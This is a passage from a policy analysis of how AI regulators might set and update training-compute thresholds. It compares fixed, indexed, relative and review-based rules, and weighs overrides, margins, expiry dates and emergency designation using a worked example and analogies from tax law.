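| Rule | Leader's run grows 30-fold | Same capability takes a tenth of the compute | Measured compute triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 | No error | Misses small developer for 36 months | Wrongly covers small developer for 36 months |
| Raised fourfold a year | Misses follower for 24 months | Misses small developer for 36 months, follower for 24 and leader for 12 | Wrongly covers small developer for 12 months; misses follower in the last 12 |
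| One tenth of the largest run | Misses follower for 33 months | Misses small developer for 36 months | Wrongly covers small developer for 3 months |
| Upward-only review | No error | Misses small developer for 36 months | Wrongly covers small developer for 30 months |
| Two-way review with designation | No error | Misses small developer for 3 months | Wrongly covers small developer for 30 months |

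After the leader's jump, the relative threshold rises to 3×10^27 at the next quarterly update, and the rule no longer covers the follower. The jump causes no problem for the fixed threshold, since the leader was already above it. But like the other four rules, the fixed threshold places no extra duties on a model 30 times as large as any before it. Lawmakers who wanted such duties would need a second, higher threshold.

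The new training method makes the small developer's models as capable as ones that used to take 5×10^26 operations to train. Only designation brings these models under the rule quickly. Using the power to lower the threshold would take 30 months to bring them in, because the next review is two years away. A power that can only raise the threshold, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would not bring them in at all.

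Lowering the threshold also becomes less useful as methods improve. *The Closing Window* warns that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small computing clusters that nobody monitors. It argues that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train one. Officials would then have trouble finding the models they were supposed to designate.

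The tripled count is the one shock that the relative threshold handles best, as the wage theory predicts. The leader's measured compute triples along with everyone else's, so the threshold rises to 3×10^26 and the small developer, now at 1.5×10^26, is below it again. The remaining three months of error come from the delay between updates, a mild version of Jadresic's problem.

A simpler remedy is to convert the threshold on the day the counting method changes, as officials did with computer export limits in 2006. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends regularly updating both thresholds and accounting standards, and updating them at the same time would remove the error in this example.

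Conversion works less well if the new counting method affects developers differently. Suppose regulators begin to count reinforcement learning. One company used 1.2×10^26 operations in pre-training and almost none afterwards. Another used 5×10^25 in pre-training and 10^26 in reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.5×10^26. The old rule covered only the first company. No threshold on the new total can cover the first company without also covering the second, whose total is higher.

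### How the assumptions affect the result

The example makes the threshold that rises fourfold a year look worse because nothing else grows. Even without a shock, that threshold would exceed the follower's training runs in January 2028 and the leader's a year later. If all training runs also grew fourfold a year, the follower's would stay above the threshold. But by January 2028 the small developer's runs would reach 2×10^26 operations, which is dangerous by the example's definition, and would still be below the threshold of 4×10^26.

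How lawmakers define danger matters even more. If they mainly fear the unknown abilities of the newest models, they might want to cover only models within a factor of ten of the leader. After the 30-fold jump, the relative threshold would then correctly drop the follower, which the fixed threshold would wrongly keep.

Officials may also judge wrongly. If they took the leader's jump as a sign that 10^26 was out of date and raised the threshold to 10^27, they would release the follower by mistake. Only the two-way rule makes this easy to correct, either at the next review or by designating the follower's models within three months.

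Delay is another risk. If officials never act, both review rules produce the same results as the fixed threshold.

### What happens when nobody agrees

The default is what happens to the threshold if lawmakers and officials do nothing. Arnold and Bernardo expect an AI law without updates to lose its intended coverage by default, possibly covering harmless models while missing dangerous ones. They also warn that California's AI bills will probably include no way to update a threshold unless someone pushes for one.

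The EU has shown that a power to update a threshold is not enough. The Commission could keep its old number by leaving the calls for a higher one undecided, without having to reject them.

The default also determines who has to compromise. Suppose one party wants a threshold of 10^25, another wants 10^27, and either can block a change. A threshold fixed at 10^26 stays there, since each party prefers it to what the other wants. If the threshold automatically rises fourfold a year, it reaches 10^27 in about 20 months, so the party that wants 10^27 can refuse every offer and wait. If the threshold automatically falls, the other party can do the same.

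Lawmakers can choose a default according to which kind of mistake people are more likely to correct. A company that a law covers unnecessarily knows it and can hire lobbyists, as computer makers did in the 1990s, but people at risk from a model the law misses may not know the model exists. This favors a default that covers too many models, at least while the duties are light.

The argument doesn't always hold. Retired people have plenty of political influence, and more of them pay tax on their benefits each year, yet Congress has not raised the thresholds for that tax. Small AI companies would probably have less influence than retirees. A default that covers too many models is easier to defend if an affected company can apply for an exemption without waiting for lawmakers to agree.

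When critics called tax indexation too complicated, Fischer replied that the useful comparison was between workable but imperfect indexing and no indexing at all. Applying the same reasoning to AI thresholds means comparing a formula with what officials are likely to do in practice, which may be nothing.

### Combining formulas and decisions

Lawmakers don't have to rely entirely on either method. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues propose that the EU adjust its threshold through regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Other designs use a formula for routine adjustments or let officials deal with exceptions quickly. The table compares the drawbacks of four additions. Capture here means that companies or politicians influence a decision to serve their own interests.

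| Addition | Certainty for companies | Risk of capture | Agency workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with an override | They know the formula but have to guess whether officials will block it | Moderate, as companies lobby over each override | Light except after a jump |
| Margin within which nothing moves | High, with an occasional larger step | Low, though companies may dispute the estimates | Light, but someone has to keep measuring |
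| Expiry date | Low as the date approaches | High at each renewal | Heavy at regular intervals |
| Emergency designation | Low, as no number guarantees that a model is exempt | High, as officials can favor or punish one company | Heavy for every model |

An override lets officials block an obviously wrong result from a formula. In the worked example, they would have three months to stop the relative threshold from rising from 10^26 to 3×10^27. If they didn't act in time, the follower would still fall below the threshold.

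A cap on each increase would protect against that failure. If the relative threshold could no more than double each quarter, it would be 2×10^26 in April and 4×10^26 in July, so the follower would stay covered for three extra months. The cap would also delay useful corrections. After the tripled count, the threshold would rise only to 2×10^26 in April, although that would be enough to release the small developer.

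Overrides can also last too long, as Britain's repeatedly extended freeze on tax thresholds shows. A law could make each override end after a year unless officials publish new reasons to keep it.

A margin prevents small changes in an estimate from moving the threshold. Published estimates of the largest run differ by a factor of two, so a compute rule would need a margin at least that wide. If the margin were fivefold, the threshold would not move when everyone's measured compute tripled, and the small developer would remain subject to the rule indefinitely. With a margin slightly above twofold, the threshold would still adjust to the tripling but would not move because of the disagreement between estimates.

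An expiry date forces lawmakers to revisit a threshold, but its effect depends on what rule applies afterward. If all duties end on that date, opponents of the law only have to block its renewal. If the current threshold instead falls to 10^25, companies whose models fall between the two thresholds have a strong reason to help renew the higher one. Congress's temporary fixes to the alternative minimum tax show how badly expiry dates can work, since Congress replaced the last fix only after the tax year had ended.

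Emergency designation is the most direct way to regulate a small but dangerous model, but officials must designate each model separately. Suppose a new method makes 50 models from small developers dangerous, and officials can designate five every three months. They would finish after 30 months, just as a lower threshold from the scheduled review took effect. Designation therefore works best for a few unusual models, and an early review of the threshold is the better response when every developer can copy the method.

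Earlier warning would help with both. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training. Officials would then know about a very large run before it began and could use the weeks or months of training to plan tests or consider an override. They would get no warning of planned runs too small to require notice.

A time limit can reduce the risk that officials use designation to punish a company. For example, an emergency designation might end after 90 days unless the agency published its evidence and gave the developer a chance to respond. The agency would have to do this while also looking for other dangerous models, so a short limit is realistic only if the agency has enough staff.
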